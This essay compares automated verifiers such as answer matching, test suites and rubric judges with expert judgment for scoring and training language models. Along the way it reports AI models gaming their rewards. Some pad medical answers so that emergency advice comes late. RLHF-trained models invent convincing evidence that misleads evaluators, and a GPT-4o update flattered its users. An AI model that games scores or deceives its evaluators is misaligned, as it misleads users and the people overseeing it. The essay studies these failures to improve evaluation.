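# When automated verifiers and expert judgment disagree about the quality of AI outputs

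## How outputs are scored and where a disagreement can arise

Developers score the outputs of language models to measure how good a model is and to train it to do better. Much of this scoring is automatic. An automated verifier is any automatic procedure that passes, fails or scores an output, such as a comparison with a known answer, a suite of software tests, or a second language model that applies written criteria. Experts in the field can also read the outputs and judge their quality. Their verdicts sometimes differ from the automatic ones, and a developer then has to decide which score to believe and which to use in training.

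*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a language model trained on checklists of medical criteria. One of its answers advised calling 911, but only after 2,165 characters. Such an answer can meet most of the items on its checklist, because it covers likely causes, tests and home care and mentions the emergency services. A doctor would still think it a bad answer for somebody who needs an ambulance. A model trained the same way responded to the five-word prompt "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters. That answer failed both of the criteria physicians had written for the case, one of which was that the emergency referral must not be so wordy or indirect that it could distract the user from seeking care.

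Physicians wrote the two criteria for grading the fever answer, but a language model applied them to the answer. On emergency referrals, the model's verdicts match physicians' verdicts about as well as the average physician's do (0.65 for both, where 1 is perfect). Its verdict therefore deserves some weight, though less than the verdict of a panel of doctors.

A criterion is a stated requirement that an output either meets or does not meet. A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted, for scoring an output.

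### Kinds of automated verifier

The simplest verifier is an answer match, in which a program extracts the final answer from the output and compares it with a reference answer. The program doesn't check the reasoning, so a right answer that rests on a wrong argument passes. It can also reject a right answer in an unfamiliar form, since a program that compares strings of characters treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites an audit of common mathematics checkers in which four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference answer. Audits like this need no human labels. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) explains that an auditor can change the meaning of a known answer, so that any acceptance is certainly an error.

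A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. It does not check the program on other inputs or measure how readable the code is. Passing every public test is therefore necessary for correctness but not sufficient, according to *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026). When researchers expanded the tests 80-fold for HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, measured pass rates fell by as much as 28.9%.

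A proof checker such as Lean checks every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. Its verdict is extremely reliable, but it covers only the formal statement. If someone translated the original problem wrongly, the checker will still accept a valid proof of the mistranslated statement.

Developers use language models to check outputs that no program can check. A model can compare an answer with a reference, allowing for differences in wording, or search the answer for errors. A rubric judge is a language model that decides whether an output meets each criterion in a rubric. It can handle free text on almost any subject, but its score doesn't reflect merits or faults that the rubric leaves out.

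These verifiers also tend to err in different directions. One study found that on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted none of the wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi caution against generalizing this pattern to whole families of verifier. For example, software tests usually err by accepting bad programs, but in one audit, tests written by a language model erred mostly by rejecting good ones.

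### Analytic and holistic scoring

Analytic scoring means judging each criterion separately and combining the results by a rule, usually addition. Syracuse University's *Analytic Rubrics*, a guide for teachers, describes scoring each part of a piece of work independently and adding up the scores, with weights if some parts matter more. Holistic scoring means giving one judgment of the whole output. The reader may have several qualities in mind but doesn't use a formula to combine them.

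It is easy to assume that automatic scoring is analytic and human scoring holistic. All four combinations exist.

| | Analytic scoring | Holistic scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | A physician marks each criterion for a medical answer as met or unmet | An examiner reads an essay and gives it one grade |
| Language model | A rubric judge gives a verdict on each criterion and a formula adds them up | A rubric-free judge says which of two answers is better overall |

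Experts have scored AI outputs analytically on a large scale. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics by physicians, includes 60,896 judgments in which a physician marked one criterion as met or unmet. Teachers have used both analytic and holistic grading, and Jönsson and Balan's *Analytic or Holistic* compared the two in an experiment with 24 teachers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) classes the widely used language model benchmark MT-Bench as holistic and HealthBench as "atomic", its term for criteria so small that the only possible verdict is yes or no. Atomic scoring is a fine-grained form of analytic scoring.

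In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried giving a language model the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. The model determines how much each criterion counts, so this is holistic scoring with a rubric as a guide.

If doctors who score holistically disagree with a language model that scores analytically, the gap may come from the change of scorer or the change of method, and the comparison alone cannot separate the two. Some researchers change only the method by using a rubric-free judge, a language model that picks the better output overall without a rubric. Because this judge is only a substitute for a human expert, its preferences also need to be compared with people's.

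### From verdicts to a score

Analytic scoring needs a rule of aggregation, which turns separate verdicts into one score. The common rule for rubrics, which Gunjal and colleagues call explicit aggregation, is a weighted average:

score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) ÷ (sum of all the weights)

When a rubric has a single criterion with weight 1, the formula reduces to a pass-or-fail check, such as an answer match.

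A rubric from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows the formula at work. The patient has been in a car accident, has neck pain and abdominal pain, and wants to know the cause. Four of the criteria, with their real weights, are that the answer:

- says the pain follows a car accident (8)
- avoids a single certain diagnosis (9)
- lists urgent warning signs (10)
- describes whiplash or neck strain as a common injury (7).

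The weights add up to 34. Hypothetical answer A reads: "After a car accident, neck pain is often whiplash. The abdominal pain may be bruising from the seat belt, though other causes are possible." It meets every criterion except the warning signs and scores 24 ÷ 34, or 0.71. Hypothetical answer B reads: "Go to an emergency department now. Several injuries could explain this. If you faint, your belly swells or your arms go numb, call an ambulance." It meets only the criteria on diagnosis and warning signs and scores 19 ÷ 34, or 0.56. A scores higher, although only B tells the patient to go to hospital. The full rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233, of which the warning signs account for about 4%.

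Someone has to choose the weights, because a list of criteria without them does not determine which of two answers is better. Gunjal and colleagues set theirs by hand, at 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. The formula would work with any other numbers.

### What training does with the score

In reinforcement learning, the score becomes a reward, the number the model is trained to increase. For each prompt, the model produces a group of answers and the verifier scores them. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common procedure, each answer's weight in this adjustment is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers pass a pass-or-fail check,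 the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing answer gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failing answer about −0.6. If all eight pass or all fail, the model learns nothing from that prompt. When the reward comes from an automated check rather than people's preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR).

Gupta and Joshi point out that this procedure amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including what it accepts by mistake. Nothing in the procedure refers to the quality the designer intended, so it can lead to reward hacking, in which the reward rises while that quality stays flat or falls.

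A score that is accurate for a model's current outputs may become less accurate once a model has trained to raise it. Most published error rates for verifiers, including those above, come from fixed sets of outputs, so they measure only current accuracy. Expert judgment can become less accurate in the same way, since a model can also learn to produce what experts happen to like.

### Reliability, validity and kappa

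Reliability is how consistently repeated or independent scorings of the same work give the same result. Validity is how well a score reflects the quality it is supposed to measure. A scoring method can be perfectly reliable and still have no validity. For example, a program that scored medical answers by counting their characters would always give the same answer the same score, but that score would not measure whether the advice was good.

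For human raters, the usual evidence of reliability is inter-rater agreement: how often, or how closely, independent raters give the same verdict. The plain percentage can mislead, because two raters who pass most of what they see will agree often even if neither reads the work. Kappa corrects for this. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give its general form:

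kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa, the most familiar version, calculates chance agreement from each rater's own pass rate. If two raters each pass 70% of items, by chance they would both pass 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of items and both fail 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so chance agreement is 58%. If they actually agree on 80% of items, kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. These raters disagree on 20% of items, compared with the 42% expected by chance.

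Kappa depends heavily on the pass rate. If each rater passes 90% of items, chance agreement rises to 82%, and the same 80% agreement gives a kappa of about −0.11, slightly worse than chance. Agreement percentages from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless the pass rates are known. A high kappa is evidence that ratings are reliable, but not that they are correct, because two raters with the same mistaken idea of a good answer will also agree very well.

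### Four sources of disagreement

Suppose the answer with the late call to 911 scores high on a rubric, but an emergency physician scores it low. The disagreement may come from the verifier, the criteria, the aggregation or the expert.

The verifier may have misapplied a criterion. If the rubric requires a clear emergency referral, a rubric judge might mark the criterion as met because the answer contains "911", although a patient could easily stop reading before that point. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 53,447 cases in which a judge credited a criterion and three stronger models unanimously disagreed. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the answer did not state, and in 29.4% it accepted a loose match, such as the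 right topic without the required claim. The weaker of their two judges made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

The criteria may also omit something. The judge could apply every line of the rubric correctly and still give the answer a high score, because no line specifies where the referral should appear or how much text may come before it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* identifies this gap in its medical checklists, which had no criterion against burying the decision under material the patient had not asked for or against recommending a needless high-risk test.

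Even when a rubric contains the right criterion and a judge applies it correctly, the method of combining scores may misstate priorities. If the judge marks the late referral as a failure, a weighted sum deducts points, but the answer can earn them back with paragraphs on hydration and common causes. The physician does not let those paragraphs make up for the late referral. Some rubric designers have built this view into the scoring rule. In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026), a confirmed breach of a critical safety requirement raises a separate flag that strong performance elsewhere cannot cancel.

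Finally, the expert may be inconsistent or biased. Another emergency physician might read the same answer, find the referral and consider it clear enough. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians split on 22.5% of all cases and on 25.8% of those about emergency referrals. The physicians in that dataset marked criteria as met 77% of the time, which would produce disagreement on about 35% of cases by chance, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only about 0.4. Differences in how strict physicians generally are explain little of this disagreement. The identity of the physician accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, while 81.8% was specific to the case and matched no feature of the rubric or the rater. The odds of a split more than doubled when information was missing, as it is in "My baby has a fever,"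 which leaves out the baby's age and temperature.

Bias is harder to detect than inconsistency because experts who share a bias can still agree with one another. If physicians as a group mistook length for thoroughness, they would all overrate the long fever answer.

Each source of disagreement needs a different fix. A more accurate judge corrects misapplied criteria but does not fill gaps in the rubric. Adding criteria does not help if an answer can fail them and still reach a high total with points from other criteria. None of these fixes makes an expert more consistent.

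### Three positions

Some people want checkable criteria to govern training. They argue that a score should rest on stated requirements that anyone can inspect and reapply with the same result. Others want expert judgment to govern. They argue that quality belongs to the whole output, and that breaking the judgment into parts can distort the grade, as Sadler wrote of student work in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*. A third group would combine the two, using checks for what criteria can state exactly and expert judgment for the rest, including whether the criteria are the right ones.

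## The case for letting checkable criteria govern

The first argument for checkable criteria is that experts are inconsistent. The same doctor may grade the same answer differently on two days, and different doctors often disagree, as physicians did on more than a fifth of the HealthBench cases. A written rule holds every answer to the same standard. People can also read a rule, find the line that produces bad scores and rewrite it, which they can't do with an overall impression. Impressions depend on tone and polish as well as substance, so a model trained on them can raise its reward by improving its style. If these arguments are right, a developer should write down what a good answer requires and train on that list, even when experts dislike some of the results.

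Supporters can draw on 70 years of research in which psychologists compared experts with simple formulas.

### Experts against formulas

In a typical study, an expert and a formula both use information about a person, such as test scores and interview ratings, to predict an outcome such as a diagnosis or a later grade. Psychologists call the expert's method clinical prediction and the formula's mechanical prediction. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) explain in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* that the methods differ in how they combine the data, whatever its source. An interviewer's ratings can go into a formula, and a psychologist can weigh test scores by intuition. Mechanical prediction therefore resembles analytic scoring with a fixed rule for combining the scores, and clinical prediction resembles holistic scoring.

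In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons of clinicians with formulas and found that the formulas nearly always did as well or better. Researchers later gathered 136 studies, and Grove and Meehl (1996) concluded in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the mechanical method was almost always as good or better. In a later preface to his book, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that no more than 5% of studies favored the clinician.

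The full meta-analysis, which Grove, Zald and colleagues published in 2000, had less lopsided results. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and substantially worse in 6% to 16%. The two were close in the rest.

Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, looked only at hiring and university admissions, using 25 samples from 17 studies. They measured accuracy by the correlation between prediction and outcome, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship. For job performance, the correlation was 0.44 for formulas and 0.28 for experts. The gap was smaller for university grades (0.58 against 0.48) and almost disappeared for other academic outcomes, such as completing a degree (0.47 against 0.46).

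The experts knew the jobs and organizations, and many had more information about the applicants than the formula used. But researchers often fitted the formulas' weights to the same people whose outcomes were being predicted, which gave the formulas an advantage. The strictest correction for this eliminated the formulas' lead for two of the outcomes but did not reverse it. Experts predicted better than the formula in only one of the 25 samples, a group of 38 students for whom faculty ratings reached 0.74 and the formula 0.54.

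### Why a model of a judge can beat the judge

A formula fitted to real outcomes reflects evidence the expert may never have seen. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) tested whether a formula could outperform an expert without that evidence, by imitating the expert. He used ratings from 29 clinical psychologists who had each tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients, rating 861 patients from 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings, then used it in place of the psychologist.

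The imitation was more accurate than the original for 86% of the psychologists. The average psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the true diagnosis, and the average imitation's correlated 0.31. When Goldberg built the imitations from only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

He explained the result with two equations:

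accuracy of the model = G × Re

accuracy of the judge = (G × Re × Rs) + (C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²))

- Re is how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the outcome.
- G is how closely the judge's weighted sum agrees with that best one.
- Rs is how well a weighted sum reproduces the judge's ratings.
- C is how well the judge's departures from the weighted sum match what the best weighted sum fails to predict.

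For the average psychologist, G was 0.68, Re 0.46, Rs 0.77 and C 0.08. The model's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The psychologist keeps only 77% of that, about 0.24, because psychologists do not apply the same weights to every patient. Some departures from the weights reflect real insight into unusual combinations of scores, which a weighted sum misses, and these add about 0.05. The total is 0.29, close to the 0.28 that Goldberg measured. Inconsistency therefore lowered the psychologists' accuracy by more than their insight raised it.

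Averaging the judgments of many experts is another way to remove inconsistency. When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, the average scored 0.35, which was better than the typical model of a single psychologist. A model of the average scored slightly lower, at 0.33. A large panel of experts can therefore match or beat a model of an expert, but every member has to judge every case, which is a lot of work for 861 patients and hardly possible for the number of answers a language model produces in training. The panel also did worse than a simple formula that researchers had fitted to real diagnoses, which scored 0.44, while none of the 29 psychologists scored above 0.39.

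Imitating judges has a limit that matters for language models. If all the judges share a mistaken belief about what a score means, a model that imitates them will make the same mistake every time.

### Choosing the criteria and weighting them

Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, suspected that the experts' weights contributed little to the imitations' accuracy. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he compared the imitations with formulas that gave each input a weight of random size in the sensible direction, and with formulas that weighted every input equally. The table shows each method's correlation with the outcome in four data sets, the first of which is Goldberg's.

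| Outcome | Average judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Graduate students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Random weights performed about as well as the experts' weights or better, and equal weights did best in every row. The 0.19 for faculty ratings is uncertain because it is based on 23 students. Different weighted sums of the same inputs tend to rank people similarly. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80.

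Dawes's results are useful to anyone who writes rubrics because they suggest that the exact weights may matter little if the criteria are good. That would weaken the obvious complaint about the weights Gunjal and colleagues set by hand, which is that nobody knows whether 0.7 is the right weight for an important criterion.

Good criteria come from experts. Dawes argued that people are skilled at choosing what to look at but poor at combining the information. His clearest example is a study by Hillel Einhorn, in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded specific features and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival.

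Dawes also described a case in which explicit criteria helped settle an argument. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullet with a hollow-point one, and civil liberties groups objected. Each side brought in ballistics experts to argue for or against particular bullets. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, divided the question. Policymakers named the qualities they cared about, such as the chance of stopping an attacker and the risk of serious injury, and ballistics experts rated each bullet on each quality. The researchers weighted the qualities equally and found a bullet that was better than the existing one at stopping an attacker and less likely to injure, and the city council accepted it. Dividing the question let the council separate disagreements about values from disagreements about ballistics, which it could not have done by comparing each side's overall impression.

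### Training on people's approval

The psychologists in Goldberg's study were inconsistent, but their patients were not trying to impress them. Training on people's approval pushes a language model to impress them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of outputs, train a reward model to predict those ratings, and then train the language model to raise the predicted rating. Like Goldberg's models of the psychologists, the reward model is consistent and shares its judges' biases.

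Several of those biases concern style. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found that people notice fewer factual errors in assertive answers. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with their mistaken view over a correct one. Kabir and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with human answers and found that people approved wordy answers that contained mistakes.

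Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how training a model on human approval affects the people who evaluate its outputs. They used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

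For reading, they trained one reward model on people's evaluations of such arguments and another on votes from ChatbotArena, a site where users compare answers from different models. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available.

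Thirty-five evaluators and 10 engineering students then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each argument and ten for each program. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but the evaluators approved more of the outputs and accepted many more of the wrong ones.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
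|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, evaluations of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, ChatbotArena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the model's outputs were harder to judge. The evaluators tried no less hard, spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs and writing slightly more tests for them. But the model now invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers, including statistics that one evaluator cited as the reason for agreeing. It also argued more consistently, whereas the untrained model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious slips that people look for first.

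When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for correct answers instead of for human approval, it became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This result is the study's strongest evidence for letting checkable criteria govern, because only the reward had changed.

The study is weaker evidence against experts. The evaluators were capable readers and programmers working against the clock, and the researchers did not test whether specialists with more time would have done better. For the reading task, the correct answers came from panels of three to five people who had no time limit. The programming result also counts partly against automatic checks, since the model learned to mislead people from a reward based on two software tests. The study shows the danger of training on an inaccurate signal, whether it comes from hurried people or from tests that check too little.

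The models in the experiment were small and are long out of date, but the problem has since appeared in a commercial product. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users.

### Developers' estimates of their own speed

People can also misjudge the value of AI output when nobody has trained the AI to please them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial by METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. It increased their time by 19%, yet afterwards they still believed AI had cut their time by about 20%.

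The slowdown finding is out of date. In a February update, METR (2026) reported on a larger trial that began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time, and new recruits took 4% less. The uncertainty range for each estimate includes a small slowdown. METR thinks the real gain was probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

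The gap between impression and measurement in the first trial remains, but it is weak evidence of whether experts can judge an output. The developers were estimating their own speed, with tools that were then unfamiliar, as Fortune noted in its report on the trial. The time measurements also didn't capture everything the developers cared about. Some developers in the later trial told METR that the quality of their code or the amount of documentation differed when they used AI.

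Their expectations also gave some indication of where AI helped more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a speedup of 12% on the tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time, compared with 6% overall. People who misjudge the average effect may still know which cases are better than others, and training often needs only that comparison. Group Relative Policy Optimization, for example, subtracts the average score of the group of answers to a prompt, so an expert who overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm.

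### How far the evidence carries over to training

Researchers who compared formulas with experts could score both against a measured outcome, such as a patient's diagnosis or a student's grades. A developer who writes a rubric for medical answers usually has nothing comparable, because no one knows what happened to the patient. Developers often test a rubric by comparing its scores with doctors' verdicts, but a test that uses those verdicts as the standard can never show that the rubric is better than the doctors. Goldberg and Dawes both recommended formulas for situations without a measured outcome. Their argument, which is plausible but an extrapolation, was that whatever held where outcomes were available would probably hold elsewhere.

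Some of the outcomes were also expert judgments. The faculty ratings in Dawes's table are professors' overall impressions of students they had taught, averaged over about five or six professors per student. Kuncel and colleagues included supervisors' ratings of employees. In these cases, the formula beat one group of experts at predicting the considered opinion of another group who knew the person better. This supports using a formula in place of a quick expert judgment, but not in place of the slower judgment that served as the standard.

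The formulas also received inputs that were already coded as numbers, as when doctors coded the biopsies. Dawes limited his claim to cases in which such coding is possible and the expert and the formula use the same inputs. When a language model applies a rubric, it has to do the coding itself from free text, and it makes the kinds of mistake that Mahmoud and colleagues counted. Adding the scores consistently doesn't correct those mistakes or fill gaps in the criteria.

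Equal weights work well under conditions that rubrics can easily violate. More of each input must always be better, or always worse, regardless of the others. Adding another common cause of neck pain may make a medical answer more useful, but not if it delays the advice to call an ambulance. The inputs should also not conflict. When two criteria do, as thoroughness and brevity do, their weights determine which answer scores higher.

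Meehl described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday night. Someone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula, because the injury is a plain fact with an obvious effect on the outcome and is too rare for the formula to include. Psychologists call this the broken-leg exception. The exception is narrow, because people who are free to overrule a formula tend to see exceptions too often, and each mistaken one makes their predictions worse. A doctor's observation that an answer buries the advice to call 911 is similar to knowing about the broken leg, but a mere feeling that the answer reads badly may not be.

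None of these studies trained anyone to raise the score. The patients filled in their questionnaires, the formula made its prediction, and the relationship between the two stayed the same. A language model in training, however, changes its answers in whatever way the formula rewards, including ways that were rare or absent when someone tested the formula.

Training also makes consistency less valuable. Formulas beat experts largely because experts make random errors. In training, random errors push the model in different directions on different examples and tend to cancel out, much as they did when Goldberg averaged his psychologists' judgments. A flaw in a rule, or a bias that experts share, pushes the model the same way every time. The danger is small when a check covers nearly everything that matters, as a proof checker does for the truth of a formal statement. It is much greater when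 the check is only two software tests. In one example from Wen and colleagues, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set.

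## The case for letting expert judgment govern

Wen and colleagues could show that two software tests were too few because they had a much fuller set to compare them with. Someone who writes a rubric for medical answers or research plans has no such set, so a person who knows the field has to notice if the rubric leaves out something important. Supporters of expert judgment conclude that the experts' idea of a good answer is the real target and that a rubric is only an attempt to describe it. They add that some of what experts know will not fit into a list written in advance. When the rubric and the experts disagree, a developer should therefore presume the rubric is wrong until someone shows otherwise.

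Many people who build rubrics already revise them to fit expert judgment. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026), a language model uses a draft rubric to predict the comments experts will make, and another model rewrites the rubric where the predictions fail. The method in *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) starts from a product's documented requirements and adds criteria where experts' reviews of real outputs expose a gap. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes a team whose experts disagreed with a rubric judge's scores. The developers changed the judge's instructions until its rankings came closer to people's.

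This argument judges quality by what experts would conclude after careful thought. A hurried expert verdict can differ from that conclusion, as can a rubric's score. The argument is strongest for work whose worth the field itself decides, such as an essay or a research proposal. It is weaker for medical advice, where the goal is the patient's health and a doctor's opinion of an answer is only an estimate of how well it serves that goal.

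### Sadler's argument against preset criteria

Royce Sadler, an education researcher, argued in detail against preset criteria in his 2009 paper on university grading. His argument covers tasks with no single right answer, such as essays, designs and clinical consultations. He excluded tasks where quality consists entirely of a few measurable properties, such as a solution method graded on whether it works, how efficiently it runs and how well it handles difficult cases, so his argument does not cover some programming tasks.

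Sadler found in conversations with academics that many who are supposed to score each criterion separately first read the whole piece and judge its quality, then fill in the scores. If the total doesn't match their judgment, they often adjust the scores until it does, and they seldom tell students or colleagues. The grade then appears to come from the criteria scores, although it was decided before them.

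Sadler traced these mismatches partly to the criteria. Published lists for grading essays usually have 6 to 12 criteria, but he had earlier gathered more than 50 from such lists. Any list short enough to use leaves out most of them, and an omitted one may be decisive for a particular essay. A teacher who notices such a quality can't openly give credit for it, because the students were promised that only the listed criteria would count.

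Criteria that look separate in a rubric can also overlap in use. A teacher who has already scored an essay's structure may find little left to score under coherence. Adding the two scores then counts much of the same merit twice.

Even with good criteria, the sum of the scores can differ from the value of the whole work. Teachers may consider a work brilliant even though it isn't outstanding on every criterion, or mediocre even though it does well on all of them. Addition lets good presentation make up for failing to address the question, which many teachers would not allow. It also ignores how criteria combine, and six criteria form 15 pairs and 42 larger combinations. For example, a bold claim may be welcome in an essay with strong evidence but a serious fault in one without it.

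Sadler proposed testing whether a list of criteria is sufficient by trying to find or create an outstanding work that does not excel on every criterion, and a poor work that is strong on all of them. If people can find neither, the list covers quality well enough. A developer could try this on a rubric, and the medical answer with the late advice to call 911 comes close to being a poor work that is strong on every criterion. But someone has to recognize the outstanding and poor works without using the list, so the test already relies on expert judgment.

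Sadler did not count how often any of these problems occur. He also admitted that holistic grading has a poor record. Teachers get tired, let one essay affect the grade of the next, and favor students they like. He thought grading each criterion separately probably has some of the same faults, but he accepted that the weaknesses of preset criteria do not by themselves justify holistic grading.

He also denied that the research on experts and formulas applies to grading. Originality is not a measurement like a test score, teachers choose the weights themselves, and there is no later outcome to check a grade against. Without such an outcome, which medical rubrics also lack, nobody can prove that the teacher is better than the formula either.

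### Knowledge that experts cannot put into words

Some criteria may be missing from every list because nobody can state them. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit and wrote that "we can know more than we can tell." Most people can pick out a friend in a crowd but could not describe the face well enough for a stranger to recognize the friend. Sadler, who drew on Polanyi, wrote that people acquire such knowledge through experience and pass it on by sharing that experience.

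In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of people's shared preferences written criteria fail to capture. They collected real decisions from seven fields, including paper acceptances, prizes, merged code and readers' votes, and divided them into 42 prediction tasks. For each task they trained three predictors. The first used only the results of computer programs, the second added a language model's scores on written criteria, and the third added the text itself. If the third predictor does better than the second, the criteria have missed something in the text that people respond to.

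The researchers searched hard for good criteria. For stories on a Reddit writing forum, they measured how often a predictor would rank a preferred story above another one, where 0.5 is guessing. Increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, and they estimated that a longer search would raise it to at most 0.668. The predictor that read the stories reached 0.79, or about 0.73 after a correction for clues unrelated to quality, so more criteria of the same kind would not have closed the gap.

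In creative writing and peer review, the criteria missed 34% to 39% of the preference that the full predictor could recover. The gap reached 26% for some mathematics tasks and 28% for some coding tasks, because decisions such as whether to merge code depend on more than correctness.

Spangher and colleagues claim only that they ruled out several other explanations for these gaps, not that the gaps are tacit knowledge. One of their results also counts against the case for experts. Criteria captured the choices of prize juries and editors best and the votes of crowds worst. There was no gap for expert-selected lists of the best stories. The preferences that are hardest to write down may therefore belong more to large communities than to individual experts.

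The predictor that read the text was a language model, so a model can learn some unstated preferences from examples. Expert judgment could therefore govern training without an expert reading every output, because a reward model could stand in for the expert, though it would also reproduce the expert's biases.

### Criteria drift

Experts may also hold criteria they could state but do not think of until they see the outputs. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) named this criteria drift. In the study, nine people who worked with language models in industry tried EvalGen, a tool that turns written criteria into automatic checks. The tool suggests criteria, the user edits them and marks some outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those marks.

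The outputs came from GPT-3.5 Turbo. For each of 100 tweets, it had to name up to three well-known people or things, describe each one in a sentence, and not list hashtags. Participants had up to 40 minutes and explained their thinking aloud.

The nine participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they developed those criteria by grading. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes, and also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Another noticed that some outputs turned "#Nike" into "Nike" and wondered whether the rule against hashtags allowed it. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said.

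Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because the changes depended on what the model produced. A different model would make different mistakes. This is a particular problem in training, because training keeps changing the outputs. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compared human-written rubrics with criteria gathered while a model was training. The new criteria included one against "over-specification and over-enumeration," a fault similar to that of the long medical answers.

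The participants who changed their criterion from "all" to "most" may have understood the task better, or they may have lowered their standard to suit the model. The study can't distinguish the two. It was also small, and its participants knew language models well but were not specialists judging work in their own field.

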